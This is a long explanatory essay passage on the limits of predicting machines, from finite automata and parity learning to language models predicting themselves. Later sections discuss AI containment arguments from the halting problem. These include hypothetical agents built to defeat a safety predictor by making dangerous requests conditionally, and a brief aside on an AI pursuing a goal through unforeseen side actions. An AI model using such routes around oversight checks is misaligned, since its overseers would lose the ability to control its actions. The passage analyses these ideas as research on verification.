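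The experimenter can predict the box without knowing its past states. If the lamp is dark and she presses 0, she can identify the new state from the lamp, which is lit in state 4 and dark in state 1. She can then predict everything the box does from that point on. Moore proved that for any machine with a known table and no equivalent states, some experiment reveals the state the machine is in when the experiment ends, and that this takes at most about n²/2 presses for a machine with n states.

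Without the table, an experimenter can never be sure what the machine will do next. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a light with two buttons. In an hour of experiments, button 0 always turns the light off and button 1 always turns it on. A two-state machine would behave this way, but so would a larger one that turns the light off permanently after somebody presses button 1 fifty times in a row, if nobody tried that during the hour. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments, some other machine would have given the same results. Observations can therefore set a lower limit on the number of states but never an upper one (Fields, 2012, *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*).

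An upper limit therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as the size of the box. In the lecture slides *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis adds two more conditions for identifying a machine. No two of its states can be equivalent, and every state must be reachable from every other, or a single press could cut the experimenter off from part of the machine.

Even then the work can be hopeless. Yannakakis gives Moore's example of a combination lock. Suppose that it has 101 states in a row and two buttons. The right button at each state moves the lock one place forward, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and a lamp lights only at the far end. There are 2^100 possible combinations, as many as a 100-bit counter has states, so nobody could try them all. The lock's state fits into seven bits. (Its combination takes another 100, but those are in the wiring.)

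The lock is much harder to identify than to predict. A person who always predicts "dark" will be right until the correct combination comes up, which may never happen. Yannakakis also lists methods by Dana Angluin, and by Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire, that identify any finite machine in a reasonable number of steps. These methods need a teacher who answers each wrong guess about the machine with a counterexample, which for the lock would have to reveal the combination.

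If the target takes no input, the predictor can only wait for its outputs. Suppose the target has at most n bits of memory. Two such machines have at most 2^(n+1) states between them, so the grouping method for minimising a machine must finish within that many rounds. If the two machines' outputs agree for that long, they therefore agree for ever. The limit is about two trillion outputs for a 40-bit target, and more than anyone could wait for if the target has 1,000 bits.

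### A register that gives itself away

Some machines can be identified from far fewer outputs. A linear feedback shift register is a row of n bits. At each step it outputs the bit at one end, shifts the others along, and fills the gap with the sum of the bits at fixed positions, added without carrying. Engineers use these registers because a well-chosen one goes through 2^n − 1 states before it repeats.

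Suppose that a three-bit register outputs 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. Each output from the fourth onwards is a sum of some of the three before it, so the predictor has to find three bits a, b and c such that

next output = a × (last output) + b × (the one before) + c × (the one before that).

The fourth output is 1, and the three before it, latest first, are 0, 0 and 1, so c must be 1. The fifth output is 0 and follows 1, 0 and 0, so a must be 0. The sixth is 1 and follows 0, 1 and 0, so b must be 1. The register therefore adds the outputs from two and three steps back, and its next four outputs will be 1, 1, 0 and 0.

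The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, from the late 1960s, efficiently predicts linear-feedback shift registers of any length from their outputs. It reads the outputs one at a time and keeps the shortest register that would have produced them, correcting it whenever it mispredicts the next output. For an n-bit register, 2n outputs are always enough. A 1,000-bit register could run for longer than the age of the universe without repeating, but after 2,000 outputs a predictor with a few thousand bits of memory can forecast all the rest.

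This works because the predictor knows in advance that the target is a linear register and roughly how large it is. Moore's theorem still applies if the predictor only suspects these things.

### A secret that takes more memory to learn than to keep

A small change makes the register's rule far harder to learn. In parity learning, the target holds a secret string of n bits. At each step it prints n random bits, then adds, without carrying, the ones at positions where the secret has a 1, and prints the result. If the secret is 101 and the random bits are 110, it prints 1, because the first and third bits count and they are 1 and 0. The learner has to find the secret or, equivalently, predict the last bit from the random ones.

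Each example is an equation about the secret, and slightly more than n of them are usually enough to solve for it. The learner can use Gaussian elimination, which combines equations to remove one unknown at a time, but storing the equations takes about n² bits of memory. The learner could also test every possible secret in turn, which takes little more than n bits of memory but an exponential number of examples.

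Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples to learn the n-bit secret. For a 1,000-bit secret, the limit is 40,000 bits. If its random bits come from outside, the target needs to store only the secret, a running sum and a ten-bit counter to mark its place, so a predictor with thirty times its memory would fail. The secret would have to be about 232 kilobytes long to defeat a 16-gigabyte laptop.

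These figures are illustrative, because the theorem establishes that the number of examples grows exponentially with n but not how quickly, so it gives no exact number for n = 1,000. The true memory limit may also be higher than n²/25. Raz describes a form of elimination that needs only about n²/4 bits, or 250,000 here. Whether a learner with memory between those two limits can succeed with a reasonable number of examples is an open question.

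The proof bounds the probability that the learner reaches any one well-informed memory state. Suppose the state records many equations about the secret. The learner can reach it only if many of the examples it receives fit those equations, and each example has an exponentially small chance of fitting. The number that must fit is proportional to n, so the chance of reaching the state is about 2^(−cn²) for some positive constant c. A learner with n²/25 bits of memory has at most 2^(n²/25) states, which is too few for these chances to add up to a substantial probability. The hard part of the paper shows that a learner gains little by organising its memory in some way other than as a record of equations.

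This limit does not apply to the register because its equations overlap. Each equation uses the same outputs as the previous one, shifted by one, so 2n bits are enough to record n equations. In parity learning, each equation has n new random bits, so writing down n equations takes n² bits.

As with the counting argument, it matters that the learner cannot go back to an example it has not stored. Raz gives this as the reason he could prove an exponential limit, while the known limits for ordinary computations, which can reread their input without storing it, are much weaker. But replaying the examples a few times does not help much. According to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023), Garg, Raz and Tal had shown that a learner who goes through the same examples twice still needs either about n^1.5 bits of memory or a number of examples that grows like 2^√n. The 2023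 paper raises the memory requirement back to the order of n² for any fixed number of passes.

Other papers extend the result to different targets. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) covers targets that multiply some bits together before adding, and mentions earlier work on secrets with only a few 1s. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) covers targets whose answers are sometimes wrong.

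Raz also turned the theorem into a cipher. Two people who share the secret can use each answer bit to encrypt one bit of a message. Unless they use the cipher an exponential number of times, an eavesdropper with less than n²/25 bits of memory cannot predict the next answer bit noticeably better than a coin toss, even after seeing all the earlier ones. This holds no matter how long she computes between messages.

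### Generators that no fast predictor can follow

Most ciphers in use instead rely on the eavesdropper having too little time, even with plenty of memory. They depend on one-way functions, which are quick to compute but can't be reversed by any fast program, except with negligible probability. A program is "fast" if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the input's length.

A cryptographic generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long output. No fast predictor can guess its next bit noticeably more often than half the time, even with the program and all the earlier bits. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved in the 1990s that such a generator can be built from any one-way function, so these generators exist if one-way functions do.

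Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub proposed a simple generator in 1986. It uses the same repeated squaring as a time-lock puzzle but keeps the numbers secret and prints only whether each is odd (1) or even (0). With a modulus of 253 and a secret start of 4, the numbers run 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236 and the generator prints 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. A predictor can defeat this small version by trying every starting number. With a modulus of thousands of bits, anyone who could predict the next bit noticeably better than chance could also factor the modulus quickly, which would break time-lock puzzles too.

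Extra memory is almost no help here. Even if a predictor has a billion times the generator's memory, it can write to only a limited amount of it in a reasonable time. With unlimited time, it needs hardly any more memory than the generator. For a 256-bit seed, it could store one candidate seed, run the generator from it, compare the result with a few hundred recorded outputs, and repeat with the next candidate. It would eventually find the right seed, after up to 2^256 (about 10^77) attempts.

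Raz's limit is a theorem, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most theorists expect that one-way functions exist, and much of banking depends on their existence.

### Targets that toss coins

If the target makes random choices, the best possible forecast of its next output is a probability. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) compares the memory needed to make this forecast with the memory needed to produce the outputs. For example, could a mouse choosing an escape path manage with a smaller brain than the fox trying to predict it?

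The paper covers sources that print 0s and 1s, where the chance of each digit depends only on the digit before. The mouse generates the digits and the fox predicts them. Suppose each digit differs from the last with probability 0.45. The fox has to remember the last digit, which is equally often 0 or 1, so it needs one bit of memory. The mouse can toss a fair coin nine times in ten and otherwise repeat its last digit. The next digit then differs from the last 45% of the time, but the mouse needs its last digit only one time in ten.

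Ruebeck and colleagues measure memory by the entropy of the machine's state. For a machine with two states, this is one bit if the states are equally common and less if one is more common. This mouse, based on an earlier design by Wolfgang Löhr, has three states ("toss", "print 0" and "print 1") and an entropy of about 0.57 bits. They derive the smallest possible generators for all sources of this kind, and the minimum for this source is about 0.44 bits. A predictor needs at least as much memory as the smallest generator, because any machine that can state the right probabilities can also draw digits from them. The gap between the smallest predictor and the smallest generator is widest when the digits are almost independent.

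The fox also has least to gain there. In this example it guesses right 55% of the time if it remembers the last digit and 50% if it remembers nothing, and this advantage shrinks to zero as the digits become independent. The mouse's saving is also somewhat abstract, because a single machine cannot have 0.44 of a bit. The figure is an average over a large number of machines whose states are compressed and stored together.

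For other sources, the gap is infinite. Suppose a target has two states, A and B, and tosses a fair coin at each step. From A it always prints 1, then stays or moves to B depending on the coin. From B the coin decides whether it prints 1 and stays or prints 0 and returns to A. A 0 shows that the target is now in A, and each 1 after that makes it more likely that the target has moved to B.

| 1s since the last 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
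|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target is in B | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 9/10 |
| Chance that the next digit is 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 | 9/20 |

After k such 1s, the chance that the next digit is 0 is k/(2k + 2). This chance is different for every k, so a predictor that always gives the right probability must be in a different state for each k. Since k has no upper limit, no finite machine can do this, even though the target has only one bit of memory and a coin.

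Exact probabilities require infinite memory, but a finite machine can come very close. A predictor with four bits can count up to 14 and treat all longer runs as the same. It is in the state for longer runs about once in 3,900 steps, and its probability is then wrong by at most about 0.03. A predictor that only has to name the more likely digit needs no memory, because the chance of a 0 never reaches one half. It can always guess "1" and be right three times in four.

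### Games between finite automata

A predictor may also face an opponent that responds to its forecasts. In matching pennies, the predictor and its opponent each choose 0 or 1, and the predictor wins if the digits match. Game theorists have studied finite automata playing this game forever. Each player picks an automaton, possibly at random, from those with a limited number of states, and the score is the long-run average payoff. Each automaton receives the other's moves as input, but not the other's transition table.

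If the predictor has the table and starting state of a target with k states, it can match every move with k states of its own. Without the table, it needs far more states. Ben-Porath (1993) proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that if the predictor's number of states is only a fixed power of its opponent's, its advantage shrinks to zero as both automata grow. Cubing the number of states triples the number of bits, so even a predictor with three times its opponent's memory has no advantage in the limit.

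The predictor's number of states has to grow exponentially with the opponent's. Neyman and Spencer (2008) showed in *Complexity and Effective Prediction* that the threshold for near-perfect prediction in matching pennies is about 2^k states, where k is the opponent's number of states. An opponent with ten bits of memory has 1,024 states, so the predictor needs about 2^1,024 states, or 1,024 bits of memory. An opponent with 37 bits has 137 billion states, so the predictor needs about 137 billion bits, roughly the whole memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Performance doesn't drop suddenly below the threshold, and a predictor with 1.999^k states still wins nearly every round.

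The winning automaton succeeds without working out its opponent's table. It stores a long list of random sequences, each slightly longer than k digits, and plays them in order. In more than k rounds, the opponent must return to a state it has already been in. If the sequence matched nearly all the opponent's moves between those two visits, repeating that stretch keeps the opponent in the same loop, and the automaton keeps winning. Otherwise, the automaton tries the next sequence. A list of nearly 2^k sequences is almost certain to contain one that works, and the automaton needs a different state for each place in the list.

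In *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, Makarov (2020) found a single automaton that beats every n-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds. Its number of states is 2^n times a fixed power of n, and he proved that no automaton with substantially fewer than 2^n states can do this.

Going through 2^1,024 sequences would take longer than any physical machine could last, and the rounds lost along the way do not affect the long-run average score. Neyman and Spencer say they have not established how long their predictor takes. But they cite a result for predictors with enough memory to record the entire game, which need a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than k log k, which is about 10,000 for 1,024 states.

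The comparison also leaves out the target's table, as it did for the combination lock. With two possible inputs, a ten-bit opponent's table takes up 21,504 bits, far more than the predictor's 1,024 bits of memory. The exponential gap is less surprising if fixed wiring counts as part of a machine's size, because most of the opponent's unpredictability comes from its table.

That explanation does not cover the other cases. The parity target's program is only a few lines long, but its secret is in its memory, and a predictor thirty times larger cannot learn it. The cryptographic generator remains unpredictable even if its program is published. Williams's simulator could predict a target with much more memory than its own when the target's program and starting state were available, but a predictor that has to infer them may fail against a much smaller target. Comparing the two memories therefore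 does not show whether prediction is possible.

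## What the limits imply for AI systems that model themselves

An AI system that predicts its own behaviour runs the program it is trying to predict, but usually cannot read it. A large language model, for example, produces every word it writes using billions of numbers called weights, which its developers set during training and then leave fixed. These weights are not part of the text the model receives as input.

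### A language model as a finite machine

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it uses the tokens in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. A simple rule picks one of them, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Nearly all large models use a design called the transformer, in which the numbers that represent each token go through a fixed stack of layers. One trip through the stack, called a pass, takes roughly the same amount of calculation whether the next token is easy or hard to predict.

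The model's weights are like a machine's wiring, and its context window is its working memory. If the model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so a million-token window holds 17 million bits, or about two megabytes. The model also keeps many intermediate results while it runs, but it could recompute them from the text in the window. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, about 66,000 times as much as its window. An ordinary laptop program has the opposite proportions, since a few kilobytes of code can fill 16 gigabytes of memory.

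Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that a transformer of fixed size with a context window of about s tokens can solve the same yes-or-no problems as a Turing machine with about s squares of tape. This holds if s is at least the length of the input and the transformer can write as many intermediate tokens as it needs.

In the easy half of the proof, a Turing machine simulates the transformer by storing the latest s tokens, calculating the next one in a separate workspace, and erasing the oldest. In the other half, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, and Li and Wang treat its window as a queue. At each step the transformer reads the oldest token and writes a new one at the end, so the contents of the tape circulate through the window and change only where the tape head is. One step of the Turing machine can require cycling through the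 whole window, so t steps may take t × s tokens. Li and Wang reduced this to t × s^c in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), where c can be arbitrarily small if the transformer is large enough. They designed the weights for these simulations, and their proofs do not show that training would produce such weights.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object to calling this Turing-completeness, because longer inputs need a longer window and a deployed model's window is fixed. They regard the theorem as a result about a family of models. A single model's capabilities then depend on how the surrounding software handles text that does not fit in the window.

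| How the software handles long text | Memory of the whole system |
|---|---|
| It replaces earlier text with a short summary | fixed, however long the input |
| It slides the window along the text and adds new tokens at the end | proportional to the length of the input |
| It lets the model read and write an external store | unlimited, if the store is |

A system that relies on summaries cannot check whether the two halves of an arbitrarily long text are identical. An unlimited store would make it as powerful as a Turing machine, but no store is unlimited in practice, so every real system is a finite machine.

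### What a full self-simulation would take

For each token, a model with 70 billion weights does about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. If it simulated itself by writing out one operation per token, it would have to write 140 billion tokens to simulate one, enough to fill a million-token context window 140,000 times. At 50 tokens per second, this would take about 89 years. Writing each token also takes 140 billion operations, so simulating one token would take about 2 × 10²² operations in total.

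The model can drop old steps from its window, as in Li and Wang's construction, so the length of this calculation doesn't by itself exhaust the memory. For a ten-token prompt, the results that one layer passes to the next might come to 80,000 numbers, which would fit in the window. But the weights would take up about 66 billion tokens even if packed as tightly as possible, which is too many to fit, and the model can't look them up unless somebody supplies them.

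Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that some programs can write out their own text, but it does not show that a particular trained network can write out its own weights. A model with external storage could read its weights from it piece by piece. If the model can also run programs on another computer, it could load a copy of itself there. Either way, the extra memory comes from outside the model, as it does for an emulator.

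Li and Wang's theorem does not remove this difficulty, because it does not count fixed amounts of memory. When a model simulates itself, its weights are a fixed amount, 66,000 times the size of its context window.

### Predicting an answer by producing it

These limits do not prevent a model from predicting what it will say. If someone asks a model which river it would name when told to name one, it can write "the Danube" and then report that it would name the Danube. This is re-execution, and it takes a few tokens instead of 140 billion for each token predicted. The model does not need to read its weights, because every forward pass already uses them.

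A model can also use re-execution to answer questions about a long text it would write. For example, it can predict whether its essay on the French Revolution would mention Napoleon by writing the essay and checking. This is no faster than writing the essay, since predicting a 2,000-token essay this way requires generating 2,000 tokens.

The model's forecast may also be wrong because the model is in a different state when it makes the forecast than when it answers. When it forecasts, its context window contains the question about itself as well as the instruction to name a river, and the extra words can change the answer. Someone else can avoid this by sending only the instruction to one copy of the model and using its answer to predict what a second copy will say, just as starting one of two identical laptops an hour early shows what the other will do.

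### When a second run gives a different answer

Two runs on the same prompt may differ because the software usually picks each token at random, according to its probability. If two runs have a 98% chance of picking the same token at each step, they produce the same 100-token answer about 13% of the time. The random choices normally come from a deterministic generator, so a second run can repeat them if it starts from the same seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets users set a seed for each request and get repeatable results, though it runs about 34% slower on average.

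A language model can produce different texts from the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a model with 235 billion weights received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The most common text appeared 78 times, so two randomly chosen runs would match in full less than 8% of the time.

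The differences arise because computers round numbers, which makes the order of additions matter. In a common number format, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and Thinking Machines Lab found that the differences come mainly from changes in batch size, which change the order of additions. A common explanation had been that a chip's many processing units finish in an unpredictable order. The same batch always gives the same results, so the server is deterministic, but users don't know how busy it is, which is one of its inputs. When the researchers made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

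Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the two answers diverged from that word on. For one model that writes out long reasoning, the standard deviation between set-ups on a set of competition mathematics problems was about nine percentage points for accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. Both figures fell to zero on those problems when the model used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

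A rerun that differs in wording may still predict the result. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit number formats and found that 49% to 100% of prompts led to different texts, depending on the model and task. When one model wrote short computer programs, the texts were identical in only 26.2% of cases, but the two formats agreed on whether the program passed its tests in 97.6%.

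### Predicting an answer without writing it out

A model that has to state its prediction immediately cannot use re-execution. Suppose it has 80 layers and would normally write 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering a question. That reasoning takes 140 trillion operations and can pass through up to 80,000 layers in sequence. To predict the answer immediately after processing the question, the model has only one pass through its 80 layers, which takes 140 billion operations.

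According to earlier results that Li and Wang summarise, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. These circuits are networks of logic gates whose number of layers stays small however long the input is. If the transformer can first write a number of tokens up to some fixed power of the input's length, it can solve every problem in P. A single pass therefore probably can't always predict the answer that written reasoning would reach. If it could, every problem in P would have a shallow circuit, which most theorists doubt.

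These results describe what happens as inputs get longer, and they don't rule out shortcuts in particular cases. A model that ends every letter with "Kind regards" can predict that ending without writing the letter. If its answer would be a single word, the forward pass that determines the word may have enough layers left to work out the word's first character too. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained models succeed at such predictions.

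### Agents smaller than their world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies the limits to any agent that is part of the world it acts in. The paper contrasts such an agent with a person playing a video game, who is outside the game and could in principle hold a complete model of it. The embedded agent is made of the same material as its surroundings and is smaller than they are. It cannot hold a complete model of its world, because that world contains the agent, its model, and much else.

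Demski and Garrabrant criticize a standard theory of ideal agents, in which the agent considers every computable world and gradually learns which one it is in. AIXI, the best-known agent of this kind, is itself uncomputable, so the worlds it considers don't include any that contain it. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a real agent has to use models that are all somewhat wrong and reason about consequences it has not had time to work out.

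By the pigeonhole principle, an agent with fewer possible states than its environment cannot represent each state of the environment differently. The agent may still act well, since a predictor needs to track only the differences that matter for its task. But it may not be able to tell which ones matter, and many mathematical guarantees about learning assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. Reflective oracles would let agents include one another among their hypotheses, but no program can do what a reflective oracle does.

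Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that an agent also cannot work out how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size ε and grows at rate λ, it exceeds a tolerance δ after at most about

T = (1/λ) × log(δ/(Cε))

steps, where C is a constant. If C is 1, the error doubles at each step, and it starts at 2⁻⁵⁰ with a tolerance of 2⁻¹⁰, predictions are good for 40 steps. Each further bit of precision adds one step. Ganguly claims that no agent can calculate its horizon for every chaotic environment, because it would have to check that the error stays small at every future time, which resembles the halting problem.

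The paper only sketches a proof, and its own formula counts against it, because an agent that has measured the error's growth rate can use the formula to get an upper limit on its horizon without checking every future time. Ganguly also suggests that long chains of reasoning in language models may go astray in the same way, but calls this illustrative rather than empirical. In the temperature-zero experiments, one changed token did alter everything after it, but the divergence vanished when the engineers kept the additions in a fixed order, so it was not an inherent limit on prediction.

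### Forecasting a stronger system's results

Roman Yampolskiy argued in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that people cannot consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its goals. A person who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent.

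This is a good argument about a person who has to predict every decision unaided and in time. But someone with a copy of a system, such as a language model, can run it and read off the decision without being as intelligent as the system. The argument also doesn't rule out people predicting some of the decisions. For example, a beginner at chess can often tell that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen.

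One can often predict what a stronger system will achieve without predicting how. Reasoning about an agent more intelligent than oneself is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and the usual example is chess. Someone who could predict every move of a champion chess program could play as well as it does, so a weaker player can't predict every move but can still predict that the program will beat an amateur.

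Chess ratings can forecast a program's average score without predicting its moves. If a program's rating is d points above its opponent's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). An advantage of 400 points gives 0.91, and one of 800 gives 0.99. The forecast uses only the two players' ratings, which are calculated from past games. It works because many different games end in the same result and the program selects moves that lead to that result.

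The forecast therefore depends on what the program is trying to achieve. If its designers had secretly set it to lose, its skill would make a loss more likely. Such a forecast also covers only the result the system aims at. Someone who correctly predicts that an AI system will raise a factory's output may not know what else the system will do to achieve that.

An AI system that designs its own successor faces the same problem, since it cannot check in advance every action of a system more capable than itself. The obvious solution is a successor that acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, but Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described a difficulty with this in 2015. To rely on such a successor, the designer would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. It cannot do so if both use the same rules of proof, because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system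 with enough arithmetic cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. The designer can prove this about a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. This limits certainty by proof, but a designer could still rely on tests and track records.

### Arguments from the halting problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that no one can build a reliable safeguard against a superintelligent machine. It defines a machine as containable if some control strategy stops the machine from acting whenever its actions would harm people and lets it act in all other cases. Such a strategy has to decide whether a given program will do harm.

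Alfonseca and colleagues show that no method can recognise harm in every program. They describe a program that takes any Turing machine T and input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then does something known to harm people. This program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a method that could recognise harm in every program would solve the halting problem, which no method can do. They apply this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world.

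The proof is correct, but being able to run any program does not make a machine's behaviour undecidable in every case. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, yet it is easy to predict when it is counting to a million. Yampolskiy, who generally doubts that people can control advanced AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof holds "only for arbitrary programs".

The definition of containment is also very demanding, because the safeguard must never stop a harmless program. A cautious safeguard could block every program it cannot show to be harmless. It would block many harmless programs too, which makes the system less useful but not less safe. Even the program in the proof is easy to contain without solving the halting problem. A guard can let T run indefinitely and block the harmful action if the program ever reaches it.

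That guard works only if it can recognise the harmful action. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) accept that a language model is finite, and attribute the difficulty of recognising dangerous programs to the software that lets the model write and run programs. They count a program as dangerous if it behaves the same way as a known dangerous one, whatever its text looks like. By Rice's theorem, no method can recognise all such programs.

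One example is an agent that asks the computer to run a harmless program p, then requests a dangerous program q if and only if p halts. Another agent, like the program D in the halting proof, runs a particular predictor on its own description and makes a dangerous request only if the predictor outputs "safe".

Both examples need a computer without fixed limits on memory or time. If the operators stop every program after an hour, a predictor can find out whether the first agent reaches q by running p for an hour on another computer. The second agent has to run the whole predictor itself, so, as with halting deciders, it cannot defeat a predictor that needs more memory or time than the operators allow the agent.

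Franco and Gershenson acknowledge that safety becomes decidable once context, values and running time are limited, but they state that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, even with a full description of the agent. PSPACE is the set of problems that a machine can solve with memory no greater than some fixed power of the input's length. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in that set, and no known method solves one quickly in every case. For a machine with limited memory, the argument therefore shows only that prediction is probably impractical in the worst cases, not that it is impossible.

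### Systems built to be checked

The systems that people build are not necessarily among the worst cases. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that some programs can be checked despite the halting problem. Engineers can restrict themselves to those programs. For example, a program always halts if all its loops have a fixed maximum number of rounds.

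In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI model for good behaviour, but argue that developers can build models from operations already proved to be safe, and should require every model to halt. If a model always halts, developers can find out what it does on a given input by running it in isolation, although this may take a very long time and leaves all other inputs untested.

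Another impossibility result, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), is compatible with this approach. Developers may need only a rulebook that certifies enough useful programs, even if it rejects many other safe ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already replied that formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They mention train scheduling as a successful use, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. This objection is serious, but it concerns how useful a checkable system could be, which the halting problem does not settle.

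Restrictions on how a system is built are much easier to check than restrictions on how it behaves. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no one can verify good behaviour over all inputs, but notes that structural properties, such as having at most 100 states, are decidable. An inspector can likewise confirm that an AI agent has no network connection, or that its software allows only ten kinds of request. How well such facts limit the harm the agent can do depends on whether the inspector has thought of every route to harm. Still, an inspector can feasibly check ten kinds of request, while nobody can yet tell what a model will do by examining its 70 billion weights.

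## Experiments on language models that predict themselves

A language model may predict its own behaviour correctly using only information that an outsider also has. For example, most chat models would correctly predict that they would refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but the same prediction would be right for most other chat models. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues argue in *Me, Myself, and π* that current tests often fail to separate self-examination from general knowledge of this kind. An experiment therefore needs a second model as a control, given the same evidence about the target. If the target still predicts itself better than the control does, it may be using information that outsiders lack, which researchers call privileged access.

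### The cross-prediction test

Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced the design in *Looking Inward* (2024). They gave a model a prompt and recorded its answer. Then, in a separate conversation, they asked the model about a property of the answer it would give. For example, they asked one model for the second character of its continuation of "Early in 1931, the". The model had continued with "Kingdom of Nejd", so the correct answer was "i". They also asked whether a number would be even, or whether the model would choose the option that made more money. The model had to reply without writing anything first, which ruled out re-execution.

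Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them, continuing their training on a smaller set of examples. They trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour and tested it on six sets of prompts left out of the training. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. As a control, they trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

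| Target | What the forecast was about | Target's own accuracy | Other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | properties of short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | properties of short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | whether pressure from the user would change its answer | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Neither lack of ability nor lack of data explains why GPT-4o forecast Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, so badly. GPT-4o was the more capable model, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5, an older model. It disappeared for Llama when the task was to predict whether a remark such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer.

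Another experiment tested whether the models had merely memorised facts about themselves. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it answered other prompts. The model had no further training on questions about itself, but its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is hard to explain if the predictions came from a fixed store of facts.

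Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself within a single pass, with some layers computing that the answer would be "Fuji" and later layers extracting the "u". They did not look inside the models to check this, but their suggestion would explain why the method failed on longer answers, which probably need more than one pass. Even after training, the models could not beat the most-common-answer rule when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. The training also did not consistently improve their results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

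### Near-identical models as a control

A model might predict itself best only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. Such a near-twin behaves almost exactly like the model it is used to predict but has no access to that model's internal state.

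Song and colleagues measured a model's preference between two sentences, or between two possible next words, in two ways. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two texts, and they also asked the model which was better and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-twin's.

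In the grammar experiment, which used 294 pairs of sentences, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but once the analysis allowed for similarity, the model had no additional advantage in predicting itself. Four sets of 1,000 word predictions, two of them made of nonsense, gave the same result. The models probably did not misunderstand the questions, because they usually picked the grammatical sentence whether judged by their replies or their probabilities.

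This is a serious objection to Binder and colleagues' conclusion, since GPT-4o and Llama 70B are very different. But it does not refute their result, because Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and Binder's models also performed poorly without it. A stronger test would fine-tune both a target model and a very similar model on the same facts about the target.

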